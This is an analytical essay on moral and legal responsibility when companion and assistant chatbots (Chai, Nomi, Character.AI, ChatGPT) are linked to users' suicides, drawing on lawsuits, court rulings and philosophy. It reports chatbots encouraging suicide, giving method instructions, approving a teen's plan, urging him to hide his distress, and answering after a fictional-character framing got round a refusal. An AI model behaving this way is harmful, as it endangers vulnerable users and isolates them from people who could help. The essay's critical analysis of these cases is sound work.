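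Eliza was a weak candidate for blame. Later models are somewhat better candidates if the test is responding to reasons, since they can explain clearly why nobody should encourage suicide. But none of these authors would blame a program for that ability alone, and it is hard to see what blame would achieve, because a model changes when its developer retrains it, whereas a person may change because they feel blamed.

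Some writers would hold programs accountable anyway, for practical reasons. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) argues that when an AI agent can do serious harm, it will be useful to have ways of holding it accountable, or its owner if one can be found. That idea suits a program that nobody controls and that has its own money, but Eliza had an owner, which journalists identified within days.

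### The responsibility gap

If the program is not to blame, perhaps nobody is. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines would cause harms for which nobody is to blame, and he called this a responsibility gap.

He starts from the two conditions for blame, knowledge and control. The maker of an ordinary machine has written its rules and can predict what it will do, and an operator who misuses it is at fault. A learning machine works out its own rules from experience and may keep changing them after it is sold. Its maker can then neither foresee nor control what it does on a particular day, so the maker cannot fairly be blamed for it, and neither can the machine. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) summarises society's choice as banning such machines or putting up with harms for which no one is responsible.

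Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, quotes Matthias's example of a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day it strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a great deal of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, but Matthias adds that it may still be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning.

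That concession matters a great deal for Chai. Nobody there could have predicted the sentence about paradise, but the company chose to offer millions of people a model tuned to be emotional, and it could foresee that some of them would be thinking about suicide. The excuse is also weaker for Eliza than for the lift, because a chatbot's underlying model normally stays fixed while a user talks to it, so a company can test the same model that its customers will use.

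According to *Chatbot convinces Belgian to commit suicide* (2023), journalists at the newspaper De Standaard made a character on the app and posed as a depressed person. The chatbot tried to cheer them up a few times but later encouraged suicide, and the app raised no alarm. The app did have a filter for sexual content, which users could switch off, so Chai was already able to screen conversations. A few days after De Standaard sent the company a screenshot, Rianlan replied with a picture of the new warning.

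Critics of Matthias argue that a developer who releases a system it cannot predict has chosen to take that risk. The philosophers Daniel Tigard and Sebastian Köhler, whom Löhr discusses, think that supposed responsibility gaps are usually either cases of negligence, as when a company tested too little, or accidents for which nobody need be responsible. Like Aristotle's reasoning about the drunk man, this argument assigns blame only if someone was at fault earlier. If a company has taken every reasonable precaution and its chatbot still contributes to a death, the critics must call that death an accident, which a bereaved family may find hard to accept.

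Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, thinks the whole problem reduces to older problems about groups. In these, either many people each contribute a little to a harm and no single contribution seems enough to justify blame, or the group itself has to bear the responsibility. Chai's case partly fits this description, since a firm called EleutherAI built GPT-J and Chai tuned it. Rianlan's answer was that it would be wrong to blame EleutherAI's model.

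Kiener (2024) argues instead, in *AI and Responsibility*, that people can owe something for a harm without being at fault. He borrows a case from Bernard Williams in which a lorry driver who has taken every care runs over a child through bad luck. The driver is not to blame, but he would wrong the child's parents if he shrugged and said it had nothing to do with him. They are entitled to an explanation, and to hear that he took care and accepts his part in what happened. Under what Kiener calls strict moral answerability, people owe such an answer whenever they cause a kind of harm they had a duty to guard against.

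Kiener argues that AI creates an abundance of responsibility rather than a shortage. Everyone who contributed to the harm is answerable for it, including engineers, testers and users, and no one is less responsible because others are responsible too. People who contributed only a little may have a weaker obligation to answer, but they still have one. In practice, though, a family with fifty people to question may get only a partial answer from each.

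Kiener's condition about causing the harm is the difficult one to apply here. In the example of the careful driver, the lorry plainly killed the child, but Verheyden thought nobody could establish from the excerpt whether Eliza's replies contributed to Pierre's death. A company can still owe a family part of an answer before anyone has proved causation. Chai could explain what it had tested, what its software recorded and why it had no warning in place. Keeping the full log private protects the family, but it also prevents the public from judging whether the company's answer is any good.

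### The "thoughts" of a Nomi chatbot

Glimpse AI, which makes the companion app Nomi, gave a very different answer two years later. Guo (2025) reported the incident for MIT Technology Review in *An AI chatbot told a user how to kill himself*. Al Nowatzki, a Minnesota podcaster who performs his chatbot conversations as comedy, had spent five months talking to a Nomi girlfriend called Erin. He was never suicidal. He wanted to test the chatbot's limits, and had steered the story until Erin was dead and speaking from the afterlife. When he wrote that he wanted to be where Erin was, the chatbot approved. When he made clear that he meant killing himself, it gave him instructions. He then asked for encouragement, saying his courage was failing, and it told him outright to kill himself.

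Nowatzki wondered whether his absurd plot had caused this, so he tried again with a new character on default settings. The new character suggested suicide methods within six prompts. He had turned on a feature that lets the chatbot write first, and the next day he found two unprompted messages, one supporting his decision and one telling him not to doubt himself.

He had reported Erin's replies and asked for a hard stop whenever suicide came up, or at least a crisis line number. A support worker answered that the company took suicide seriously but did not want to put "any censorship on our AI's language and thoughts". The company's advertising used similar language, describing a Nomi as having "memory and a soul". *Chatbots and Agency* (Raicu, 2025) quotes a company blog post promising that unprompted messages would reflect "what they are actually thinking about or doing".

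If Nomi chatbots do think, the company resembles an employer that puts a new worker alone in a room with lonely people, learns that the worker has been urging some of them to die, and declines to intervene out of respect for the worker's opinions. Nobody would excuse the employer. The worker would be guilty too, but that would not reduce the employer's guilt, because, as Kiener argues, responsibility is not a fixed amount to be divided. Even if a thinking machine had some claim to speak freely, that claim would hardly outweigh a user's life.

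Nomi's censorship excuse fails for either of two reasons. If the chatbots do not think, they have no thoughts to censor, as Nowatzki himself told the company. And Meetali Jain, a lawyer suing another chatbot company, told Guo that what Nomi called censorship was simply guardrails.

A maker might have a real excuse if it could not have controlled its product or foreseen the danger, but the program's agency would add nothing to that excuse. Glimpse AI could hardly use it, because users had been reporting on the company's own chat server since 2023 that Nomi chatbots brought up suicide. The company also claimed some control when it told Guo that it was "deeply teaching" its AI to listen and care. It mentioned malicious users who get around the chatbot's "natural prosocial instincts". Nowatzki did provoke the first conversation, but malice does not explain why a default character approved of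 suicide so soon, or why messages arrived while he was away.

The company's one better argument, which it made to Guo, was that blocking words and refusing every conversation about suicide can also do harm. This argument concerns users, but it supports only a chatbot that listens to them, not one that tells them to go ahead with suicide.

Describing a chatbot as having thoughts may even add to its maker's fault. Brosnahan and Lipińska (2026), in *Speaking to No One*, argue that chatbot language strongly implies a speaker who understands and remembers, when no such speaker exists. A vulnerable user who notices the mismatch may decide that the speaker is there but constrained or suppressed. A company that describes safety filters as censorship gives users that explanation. The risk was already known, because people became emotionally attached to Joseph Weizenbaum's simple ELIZA program in the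 1960s. The habit of attributing a mind to software is still called the ELIZA effect, after the program whose name Pierre's chatbot shared.

### Encouraging without meaning to

A company might fall back on the argument that if the program meant nothing by its words, it did not encourage anybody and only produced text that happened to have an effect.

The philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished between saying something, what a speaker does in saying it, and what a speaker brings about by saying it. *The Polite Liar* (2025) applies this distinction to a chatbot that gives the time of a meeting without checking a calendar. On its analysis, the chatbot produces a sentence, makes an assertion, and leads the user to rely on it. Many philosophers doubt that the chatbot asserts anything. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) describes one group that denies that language models can perform any speech acts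 and another that thinks they can perform a few, mainly assertions.

Löhr thinks the doubters face a problem too. A promise creates an obligation to the person who receives it. Eliza's statement to Pierre that it would stay with him forever had the form of a promise, but nobody was obliged to keep it. One popular answer is that chatbots speak on behalf of the companies that run them. That works when a shopping assistant confirms an order, but it would be absurd to say that Chai Research had promised to live with Pierre in paradise. Löhr concludes that people must either extend the idea of responsibility to cover chatbots or accept that chatbots do not really speak, and he prefers to extend it.

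Encouragement is easier to deal with than promising, because much of it requires neither an obligation nor sincerity. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) argues that a chatbot can offer only a rote apology, since a serious one takes responsibility and expresses remorse. Encouragement can work even when it is empty, whereas an empty apology fails to do what apologies are for. William Melchert-Dinkel falsely promised the people he wrote to that he would die alongside them, and they were no safer because he didn't mean it.

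The word "encourage" also has two senses. One is urging, which probably requires the speaker to intend that the other person act. The other is the effect of giving someone courage, which things without intentions often have, as when good weather encourages people to walk to work. The Minnesota Supreme Court's definition, giving courage, confidence or hope, fits the second sense, in which a program can certainly encourage someone.

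However, a message's effects alone are a poor test of whether it encourages suicide. Nowatzki was in no danger, so the message telling him to kill himself did not embolden him, but it was still a clear case of encouragement. Conversely, a sad song or a kind remark about heaven might move someone towards suicide without encouraging it in any sense worth forbidding.

A person in the user's position would naturally take the two Nomi messages and Eliza's last questions as encouragement. If he has just said that he wants to die and is then told that his decision has someone's full support, he will understand that as approval, whether or not the program can approve of anything. English law already separates whether an act is "capable of encouraging" from the intention behind it. A duty for chatbot companies can use the first part alone. They would have to prevent replies that a suicidal user would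 reasonably read as a reason, a push or approval, regardless of what the program meant.

A drawback of this reading is that reasonable readers disagree, and Pierre was no longer reading as most people would. He had taken a Bible verse as a sign from Eliza that he should die. No company can guard against every private meaning a user may find in its chatbot's words, but it can be expected to notice when a user explains that meaning in the chat, as Pierre did.

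## Sewell Setzer and Character.AI: who answers for the words of a fictional character

Pierre told Eliza what he took its words to mean. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old Florida boy who died by suicide on 28 February 2024, wrote less plainly, and the last reply he received from a chatbot can be read either as innocent or as encouraging suicide.

Sewell had spent ten months using Character.AI, an app on which people chat with invented characters. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with the company's two founders and Google. Her lawyers' summary, Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*, describes the case as the first wrongful death suit against an AI chatbot company.

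### What the family alleges

The case never went to trial, so the family's claims remain allegations. *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (Garcia, 2025), submitted to the US Senate, includes a copy of the court order that recounts most of them.

Sewell chatted mainly with characters from the television series *Game of Thrones*, especially the queen Daenerys Targaryen. He wrote as invented personas, including one named Daenero. The Daenerys character told him it loved him and asked him to ignore other women. Within months he had withdrawn from his family and left his basketball team. A therapist who didn't know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and suspected social media was the cause. Sewell wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without the character, and that they both became depressed when they were apart.

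The character once asked him whether he was considering suicide, and he said he was afraid of a painful death. ABA Journal's *Her teenage son killed himself after talking to a chatbot*, like the complaint, gives the character's answer as "That's not a reason not to go through with it", which sounds like clear encouragement. ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* quotes the answer more fully, beginning with "Don't talk that way". So the character first discourages him and then, if the words are read literally, tells him that his fear should not stop him. A person who wrote this might have added the second "not" by mistake. Elsewhere the character told him "don't even consider that!"

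Garcia's lawyers say the character also kept returning to suicide and to "shifting", the idea that a person can move from this world into another. Garcia told the Senate that it never advised Sewell to talk to a human who could help.

On 23 February 2024 Sewell's parents took away his phone until the end of the school year. Five days later he found it and wrote to the Daenerys character, promising to come home. The character asked him to come as soon as possible. He asked what it would say if he could come home right now, and it answered, "please do my sweet king". He died soon afterwards.

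### Whose reading counts

In the story, the line is a queen asking a distant lover to return, but a boy who had come to see death as the way to reach her would take it as an invitation to die. Nobody at Character Technologies wrote the line, so we can't settle which meaning is right by appealing to an author's intention.

Sewell wrote in his private journal, where he was not playing a role, that he missed the character. This weakens a defence the company could offer, that the character was speaking to Daenero, not Sewell, and that one fictional person may invite another to a fictional palace. Actors do the same on stage without expecting anyone to accept, but they work from a script that is not about their own lives.

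An earlier exchange supports both readings. Sewell told the character that he lived in a cruel world where he was meaningless, which suggests he wanted to leave it. But he also promised to keep living and keep trying to get back to her, so at that point the thought of reaching her was a reason to stay alive.

The fairest judge of the last reply is a reasonable person who has read the whole conversation. That reader would know that Sewell had talked about suicide and that he could not travel to a queen in a television series. They might also notice that he asked what would happen if he *could* come home. People in role-play usually narrate what they do, as Sewell did when he wrote that he was hugging a character, and he could have narrated his arrival in the same way. Asking instead suggests that he meant something outside the story. The reader might not be certain, but would ask him what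 he meant before saying "please do".

By that standard the reply encouraged suicide, though less clearly than the Nomi messages did. But characters in tragedies often talk about death and going home, and an app that stopped to check every such line would spoil a lot of harmless fiction. The check makes more sense once a user has talked about suicide outside the plot, or in a plot that plainly follows their own life.

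Sewell was not the only child thinking about another world. Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, died by suicide three months before he did, after confiding in a different Character.AI character. Both children had written "I will shift" over and over in their notebooks.

It is unclear how much of the earlier conversation was still in the model's context on the last evening. If the talk of suicide was no longer there, the reply was a natural continuation of a love story, and the mistake was designing an app that didn't retain such information. Sewell also sent other messages in his final minutes. The family's lawyers call one of them their most significant evidence, but it is redacted in the public version of their court filing. Garcia told the Senate that she had not been allowed to read it herself, because the company claimed that her son's last messages were trade secrets.

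### Chatbots as props in a game

Voinea and colleagues accept that these conversations are fiction and still hold the company responsible. They start from the philosopher Kendall Walton's theory that people engage with fiction the way children play make-believe. When children play doctors, a cup may serve as a stethoscope. The cup is a prop, an object that guides what the players imagine. A novel is also a prop, and anyone who reads Dostoevsky's *The Idiot* has to imagine that its hero has epilepsy. The resulting feelings can be strong even without a false belief, as when a film about snakes frightens people who know there is no snake in the room.

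In a chat, the prop is the text the model produces. Because this text responds to the user, the user and the model build the story together. Voinea and colleagues compare chatbots with novels and video games on four dimensions.

| | Novel | Video game | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creator's control | Complete before publication, very little afterwards | Sets the rules and can update them | Sets the character's outline and limits, and can change them at any time |
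| Fictional world | Fixed and the same for everyone | Partly fixed, partly responsive | Different for each user and changing with each message |
| Audience's part | Reads and interprets | Acts within the rules | Helps to write the story |
| Experience | Stops at the end of a chapter or the book | Usually has levels or missions | Always available, with no natural end |

Voinea and colleagues argue that having less control over the exact content of a chat than over a novel does not reduce creators' responsibility, because their standard of prudence depends only on what a creator could foresee and prevent. Novelists cannot watch their readers or alter a copy that someone has already bought, while game companies can study how people play and adjust the rules. Chatbot companies can follow individual conversations, interrupt them and change how every character behaves. When the makers of the companion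 app Replika noticed that its chatbots were sexually harassing users, they cut back the erotic role-play.

Voinea and colleagues also accuse companies of making "leaky" fiction by deliberately weakening the barrier between the story and real life. A novel has chapters and a cover, but a companion chatbot appears in what looks like an ordinary messaging app, remembers past conversations and may complain that it missed you. Garcia's suit describes similar features in Character.AI's characters, which stuttered, wrote "uhm", displayed typing dots and often insisted that they were real people.

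The paper's summary holds companies morally responsible when the use of a chatbot leads to harm, but by the end, responsibility depends on whether the company took reasonable steps against risks it could manage. The second, weaker version is easier to defend because it does not blame a company that took every such step if a user still died by suicide.

Character Technologies could foresee a relationship like Sewell's much more easily than the phrase "come home." Voinea and colleagues concede that monitoring software has difficulty interpreting idioms and context-dependent meanings, and "come home" is very hard for it to detect. But the company could foresee without software that some teenagers would fall in love with a character that says it loves them, and that some of those teenagers would be suicidal, so it cannot escape responsibility by choosing not to monitor conversations. Explicit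 conversations about suicide are far easier to detect than veiled ones, so the case against the company rests more on what its app did after Sewell's earlier, explicit conversation than on the last reply.

Voinea and colleagues recommend several steps, including regular reminders that the character is fictional, time limits for minors, less memory, less first-person language, tests that try to provoke harmful replies, and outside audits. If grave harms keep recurring despite these steps, they think the company may have to withdraw the chatbot.

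### Young Werther, and users who know better

The hero of Goethe's 1774 novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther* dies by suicide, and people reported a rise in suicides among young men who had read it. Few would now call Goethe responsible for those deaths, so a defender of Character Technologies may ask why the company should be treated differently.

Monitoring and control are part of the answer, but so is the fact that Werther never speaks to the reader about the reader's own life. Suppose a young man had written to Goethe that he was thinking of killing himself as Werther did, and had received a reply in Werther's voice saying "please do". Goethe could hardly have excused that reply by saying that Werther was invented. Character Technologies resembles an author who sets up a machine to answer thousands of such letters and reads almost none of them. The author has not approved any particular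 answer, but did decide to let the machine reply.

Many people who love a chatbot know that it is not a person. Voinea and colleagues discuss a woman who said she did not believe her ChatGPT boyfriend was real, but that his effects on her life were. Another user compared the experience to reading romance novels. If people can be deeply moved by a character they know is fictional, a company cannot clear itself by saying that the user should have known better. Character.AI warned users that everything its characters said was made up. Such a warning corrects a false belief, but on Walton's theory, fiction can affect people who have no false beliefs about it.

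This is also awkward for Voinea and colleagues, whose main recommendations include reminders. Reminders may help users who have forgotten they are talking to a chatbot, but they can do little for someone who knew all along and is attached anyway.

Garcia alleges that Sewell was too young to understand that Daenerys was not real. His journal partly supports this, because it describes her as missing him. The talk of shifting supports it more strongly. Readers of *The Idiot* know that they cannot step into the book to warn its hero, and Walton treats this separation as part of how fiction works. A boy who believes he can cross into the fiction is no longer playing make-believe. Walton's theory therefore explains Sewell's attachment better than it explains how the attachment became dangerous.

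### Dividing the responsibility

Character Technologies trained the model and ran the app, so it carries both the developer's and the platform's share of responsibility. Until the summer of 2024, the app was rated suitable for children of 12. After Garcia sued, the company pointed to a separate model for users under 18 and a pop-up that directs some users to a crisis line, in a statement quoted in Dupré's *Judge Slaps Down Attempt to Throw Out Lawsuit*. In November 2025 it barred minors from chatting with its characters. These later safeguards show that the company had the power to add them, though they do not prove that it was negligent to leave them out before.

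Google's share of the responsibility is harder to judge. Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had built a chatbot at Google, but Google refused to release it, citing its safety policies. They left in 2021 to start their own company. Google began selling that company specialised computing services in May 2023, and in August 2024 the two firms announced a $2.7 billion deal under which Google licensed the technology and rehired both founders. Google told the court that it had "no role" in Sewell's death, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Shazeer swore that the new model contained none of Google's code or data, and that until March 2023 most of the computing power came from Microsoft and Oracle. If he is right, the app existed and Sewell had joined it before Google supplied it. But Google's knowledge of the risk counts against it, because its own staff had studied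 the danger that people would read too much into a chatbot's words.

Users can also write characters for others to talk to. They supply a name, a description and a definition of how the character should behave, and the company's model determines most of the rest of its behavior. When Garcia's side tested this, a character kissed the tester after a few exchanges even though its definition ruled out kissing. A fan who writes a Daenerys character can hardly foresee a stranger's conversation with it, let alone interrupt it, so the fan's position is much closer to Goethe's than the company's is.

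Some writers deserve more blame than that. Dupré's colleagues found characters devoted to self-harm on the app weeks after news of the lawsuit. Fortune (2025) reported that in March 2025 Garcia discovered characters that imitated her dead son. The people who made these characters chose the subject, but the company hosted the characters and could delete them.

Parents have a stronger duty to look after a child than any company does. Sewell's parents limited his screen time, took him to a therapist and took away his phone. They did not know what he was doing on the app, and its age rating gave them little reason to ask. In ABC News' *An AI chatbot pushed a teen to kill himself*, James Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, blamed the lack of guardrails but also called the case a wake-up call for parents. That seems right for the future, because parents who have heard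 of the case know of a risk that Garcia did not, and can fairly be expected to act on it.

### What the court decided

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando let most of the suit go ahead. At that stage she had to assume Garcia's allegations were true and decide only whether they would support a legal claim.

The companies' main defence was the First Amendment. According to a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, their motion cited many cases in which courts had dismissed claims against media companies over speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. Conway allowed Character Technologies to argue on behalf of its users, who may have a right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that point. The defendants had compared chatbots to video games and social media without explaining how they were alike.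 The First Amendment protects games because they communicate ideas, and she doubted that a language model's output expresses anything in the same way. She drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether any human makes an expressive choice when a company lets a language model decide which posts are hateful.

Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) overstated the ruling when it announced that the chatbot's outputs are not protected speech because no human intention lies behind them. Conway left that question open, and she agreed with the defendants that the intention test belongs to cases about expressive conduct, such as flag burning. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) says the ruling "misses the mark", and FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls her analysis cursory. The critics have a point, since a reader can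 take an idea from a sentence that nobody meant. Even so, calling the output speech would not have ended the case, because courts do not always protect speech that encourages suicide. Minnesota's highest court protected a man who had encouraged suicide in words, but the Massachusetts court upheld Michelle Carter's conviction for her words.

Conway also had to decide whether the app was a product. In Florida the maker of a defective product can be liable without having been careless, but courts do not usually count ideas and words as products. She treated Character.AI as a product where the claims concern the app's design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages or its characters' human mannerisms, but not where they concern the ideas it expresses. This lets a family sue without proving that "please do" was encouragement. But design and ideas are hard to separate in a chatbot, because a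 language model's sentences result from its design. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects, and a lawyer could say the same of nearly anything a chatbot writes.

On negligence, Conway found no legal authority for the claim that the company had taken charge of Sewell as a hospital takes charge of a patient. But she held that releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control, which was enough for a duty to take precautions. Voinea and colleagues base moral responsibility on the same two conditions, foreseeability and control. Conway also allowed the claim that Google had aided and abetted the harm to proceed, and dismissed only the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

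### Settlement and bankruptcy

Goldman had warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins of this kind might give plaintiffs false hope. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or ask to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The parties did not disclose the terms. No jury decided whether the app was defective or whether it caused Sewell's death, and no higher court reviewed the ruling on speech.

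Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, naming "potential litigation related liabilities" among its reasons. By then it had agreed to sell assets to the Walt Disney Company for $20 million. That is less than one per cent of the value of the 2024 deal with Google, although the two deals covered different things.

Bankruptcy normally halts private lawsuits against a company, and the people suing it must share what is left with other creditors. A buyer can often acquire the business without taking on old claims. Families who had not settled may therefore recover little from Character Technologies, which makes claims against Google and the founders more important. States can usually continue suits to enforce their laws, and Kentucky and Pennsylvania both sued the company in 2026.

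None of this changes who was to blame, since the people who made the decisions are still there to explain them. Any company that takes over the app will have its own duty, and it cannot claim ignorance of the danger, as the app's first owners might have tried to. About forty state attorneys general have called for protections on any user data sold in the bankruptcy, which would help keep users' chats private. But a bereaved parent would need those chats as evidence, so somebody has to keep them long enough for the parent to request them.

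## Adam Raine: help with a plan, repeated referrals, and what the company knew

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from southern California, told ChatGPT explicitly that he intended to kill himself and named a date, whereas Sewell Setzer's words about coming home were ambiguous. Adam died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, found the conversations afterwards and sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025.

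ChatGPT, running on a model called GPT-4o, was acting as an ordinary assistant rather than playing a queen or a lover. It urged Adam many times to get help. The family alleges that it also answered his practical questions about suicide, advised him to hide his distress and offered to help him write a farewell letter.

Both accounts of these conversations come from parties with a stake in the case, which no jury has yet heard. In the *First Amended Complaint*, the family's lawyers at Edelson PC quote the chats at length, but they chose the passages and often cut them short. In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI called the death devastating and denied responsibility.

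### The alleged replies

Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, for geometry, chemistry and Spanish. By late autumn he was writing about loneliness, and about feeling nothing after his grandmother and his dog died. In December he wrote that he found it calming to know he could end his life if something went terribly wrong. In March and early April he told ChatGPT about four suicide attempts in two weeks.

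The lawyers say that ChatGPT began discussing methods in January. It answered Adam's questions, sometimes adding a crisis line. On 21 March it at first gave him crisis resources instead of answering, but it answered after he said he was building a character. On his last night he sent a photograph of his preparations and asked whether they would work. ChatGPT assessed them and offered to improve them.

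Most of these answers enabled suicide without urging it, so they fit the Minnesota Supreme Court's definition of assisting better than its definition of encouraging. The chatbot also assessed Adam's own preparations and told him they were adequate, which a book could not have done. Such an answer removes doubt, and doubt may have been part of what was keeping Adam alive. In one reply, the chatbot told him that what he had made was "not bad at all", which gave him both technical help and approval.

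ChatGPT advised Adam to hide signs that could have led someone to rescue him. After one attempt, he asked whether anyone would notice an injury, and ChatGPT suggested clothes that would cover it. Three days later, when he described a difficult talk with his mother, ChatGPT said it was "honestly wise" to avoid opening up to her about this kind of pain. Within minutes, he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plan where someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to, and added: "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you."

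The lawyers cut the middle of that reply, and the missing words might soften it. Adam wanted to be caught, and ChatGPT asked him to keep the evidence out of sight, though the reply could also be read as asking a boy to put away something dangerous and talk instead. In Fiona Woollard's terms, his wish to be found was a barrier that belonged to him, so talking him out of it was doing harm, not merely allowing it.

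In other replies, ChatGPT presented itself as a better confidant than the people around Adam. When he said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it answered that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see", but that ChatGPT had seen everything and was still there. If Adam believed this, he had less reason to follow any later advice to talk to someone he trusted.

In his last days Adam said he did not want his parents to think they had done something wrong. ChatGPT replied that they would carry the weight of his death for the rest of their lives, but "That doesn't mean you owe them survival". It then offered to help him write them a letter. By making this offer, ChatGPT treated his death as already decided, though the offer was not technical help, since a letter does not make suicide physically easier. The sentence about survival is worse, because Adam had told ChatGPT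 months earlier that he lived for his family, and ChatGPT was now arguing against that reason for living.

Some replies approved of the plan outright. According to the complaint, ChatGPT called one version of it "strangely coherent" and said that the date Adam was considering made complete sense. Under the working definition, approval counts as active encouragement, even though none of these replies told him to die.

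Other replies were good. On 10 March Adam wrote that he had prepared to kill himself many times but had never been able to go through with it. ChatGPT answered that something was still keeping him here, and that "that part of you that hesitates is worth listening to". The lawyers present this exchange as an example of ChatGPT encouraging him, which is unfair, because the reply is close to what a sensible friend would say.

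### Whether referrals cancel other replies

OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed Adam more than 100 times to crisis resources or to people he trusted. His parents' lawyers do not deny that it made referrals, but they call the crisis resources perfunctory and the suggestions to seek help gentle.

A referral goes some way towards meeting a positive duty to help, so a hundred of them are a good answer to the charge that ChatGPT did nothing for Adam. They do little to answer the charge that it harmed him, because helping someone does not earn the right to harm them. If ChatGPT approved of Adam's plan, only a reply that took back the approval could withdraw it, and giving him a helpline number the next day did not do that.

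Referrals can still change how a user would understand the replies around them. A factual answer sounds less like approval when it comes with a serious attempt to get the user to safety, though it makes the act just as easy. In some replies, the chatbot also allegedly undermined its referrals directly. It allegedly told Raine that he would be wise not to talk to his mother, which would make its advice to talk to a trusted person of little use to him.

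The lawyers say that OpenAI's software flagged 377 messages in Adam's chats for self-harm. If each referral had responded to a different flagged message, about 270 flagged messages would have gone without one. The referrals may not match the flagged messages one to one, and people would soon stop using a chatbot that recited a helpline after every sentence. Still, the number of flagged messages weakens the impression that ChatGPT kept steering Adam towards help.

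The repetition also counts against the company because a referral that has already failed dozens of times is unlikely to work the next time. OpenAI says Adam reported that people he trusted ignored him when he reached out. If he did write that, telling him again to reach out was not enough, and he needed help finding someone who would respond.

In its last reply, ChatGPT confirmed that Adam's preparations could work, told him that he wanted to die because he was "tired of being strong", and asked him to talk before doing anything final. The lawyers omit that request when they first describe the exchange and include it more than sixty paragraphs later. The request counts in ChatGPT's favour, but it came after the confirmation, in a message that had just described his wish to die as a natural response to the world. Someone reading such a message at four in the morning may take from it whichever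 part he was looking for.

### What the software recorded

Edelson PC alleges that OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 377 messages for self-harm, and that 181 of these scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than twenty a week by April. ChatGPT's memory feature, which carries details from one chat to the next, had recorded that Adam was 16 and that he called ChatGPT his "primary lifeline".

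Some of the lawyers' figures are weaker evidence than they seem. They count 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT, but ChatGPT's total presumably includes many of its referrals to a suicide helpline. They also say that Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. Someone who writes ten times as much will set off roughly ten times as many flags even if his state of mind has not changed. The 23 high scores are better evidence, and Adam's own words are better still. He wrote one night that he was going to kill himself, and a few hours later that he still wanted to.

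The lawyers say the software gave the most important message, a photograph Adam sent on his final night, a score of 0% for self-harm. Yet the language model's reply in the same conversation acknowledged the danger, saying "I know what you're asking, and I won't look away from it". The score makes it harder to argue that OpenAI knew what was happening that night, but easier to argue that the product was defective.

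### Whether a flag is knowledge

Nobody will blame a shopkeeper for selling something to a stranger who later uses it to die. But he does wrong by making the same sale if the customer has first explained what it is for. He can no longer plead ignorance, and he has gone ahead despite knowing a decisive reason to stop.

In their account of OpenAI's monitoring, the family's lawyers don't name any employee who read Adam's chats while he was alive, and rely instead on what the software recorded. OpenAI can say that a number in a database doesn't mean any employee was aware of the chats, and that nobody at the company knew Adam existed.

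But organisations know things through their procedures as well as their staff. A bank knows that an account is overdrawn even if no clerk has looked at it, because its software records the overdraft and refuses the next payment. The record counts as the bank's knowledge because the bank has arranged to act on it. OpenAI's flags only partly met that test. The company had arranged to collect them, but the family alleges that they never stopped a conversation with Adam. The family's lawyers contrast this with copyright. ChatGPT declines to reproduce the full text of a book, and it once declined Adam's request for a picture of a public figure.

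Under the bank test alone, a company would benefit from ignoring its own flags, because a flag that triggers nothing would never count as knowledge. But the usual condition for blame also covers what someone could have known, and OpenAI had already built the means of finding out. If some of the scores in the complaint turn out to come from running the messages through the moderation tool later, they would still show what the company could easily have known, though not what it had on record.

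OpenAI's strongest reply is that so many users are in distress every week that its staff could not read every flagged chat, and most users would not want them to. But the software could respond to a flag without involving a person. It could at least stop giving practical answers for the rest of the conversation, and perhaps the next few, while continuing to talk. If the flag was a false alarm, a crime novelist, for example, would go without an answer. Alerting a parent or the police is much more intrusive and needs a stronger justification.

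OpenAI faces a similar argument about violence. Families of people killed and injured in a school shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, allege that the company had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" and did not alert the authorities, according to Michigan Public (2026). In a case over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, as Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports. Those plaintiffs want to establish a duty to report someone, whereas the Raines can win with a more modest duty because they mainly object to what ChatGPT itself wrote.

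They also allege that the company knew about the weakness in general. GPT-4o scored 100% on OpenAI's single-question tests of how it handled requests for self-harm instructions, but 73.5% when OpenAI later tested it on conversations with several turns. The company published the second figure in August 2025, four months after Adam died, so it doesn't show what anyone there knew in April. But a more realistic test would have revealed the weakness, and a company that markets a product for long conversations had good reason to run one.

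### Earlier risk and a free choice

OpenAI points out in its answer that Adam had thought about suicide for years before he used ChatGPT, and Adam wrote in his own messages that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. The company also says he told ChatGPT that he had found detailed information about suicide elsewhere, including on another AI platform and a website about the subject.

Adam's earlier risk of suicide makes it more likely that he would have died without ChatGPT, which weakens the claim that ChatGPT caused his death. But once he had disclosed that risk, the harm was also easier to foresee. The law generally holds a careless defendant liable for injuring a frail person even if a sturdier one would have been unhurt, and it's hard to see why a fragile state of mind should be different when the person has described it in detail.

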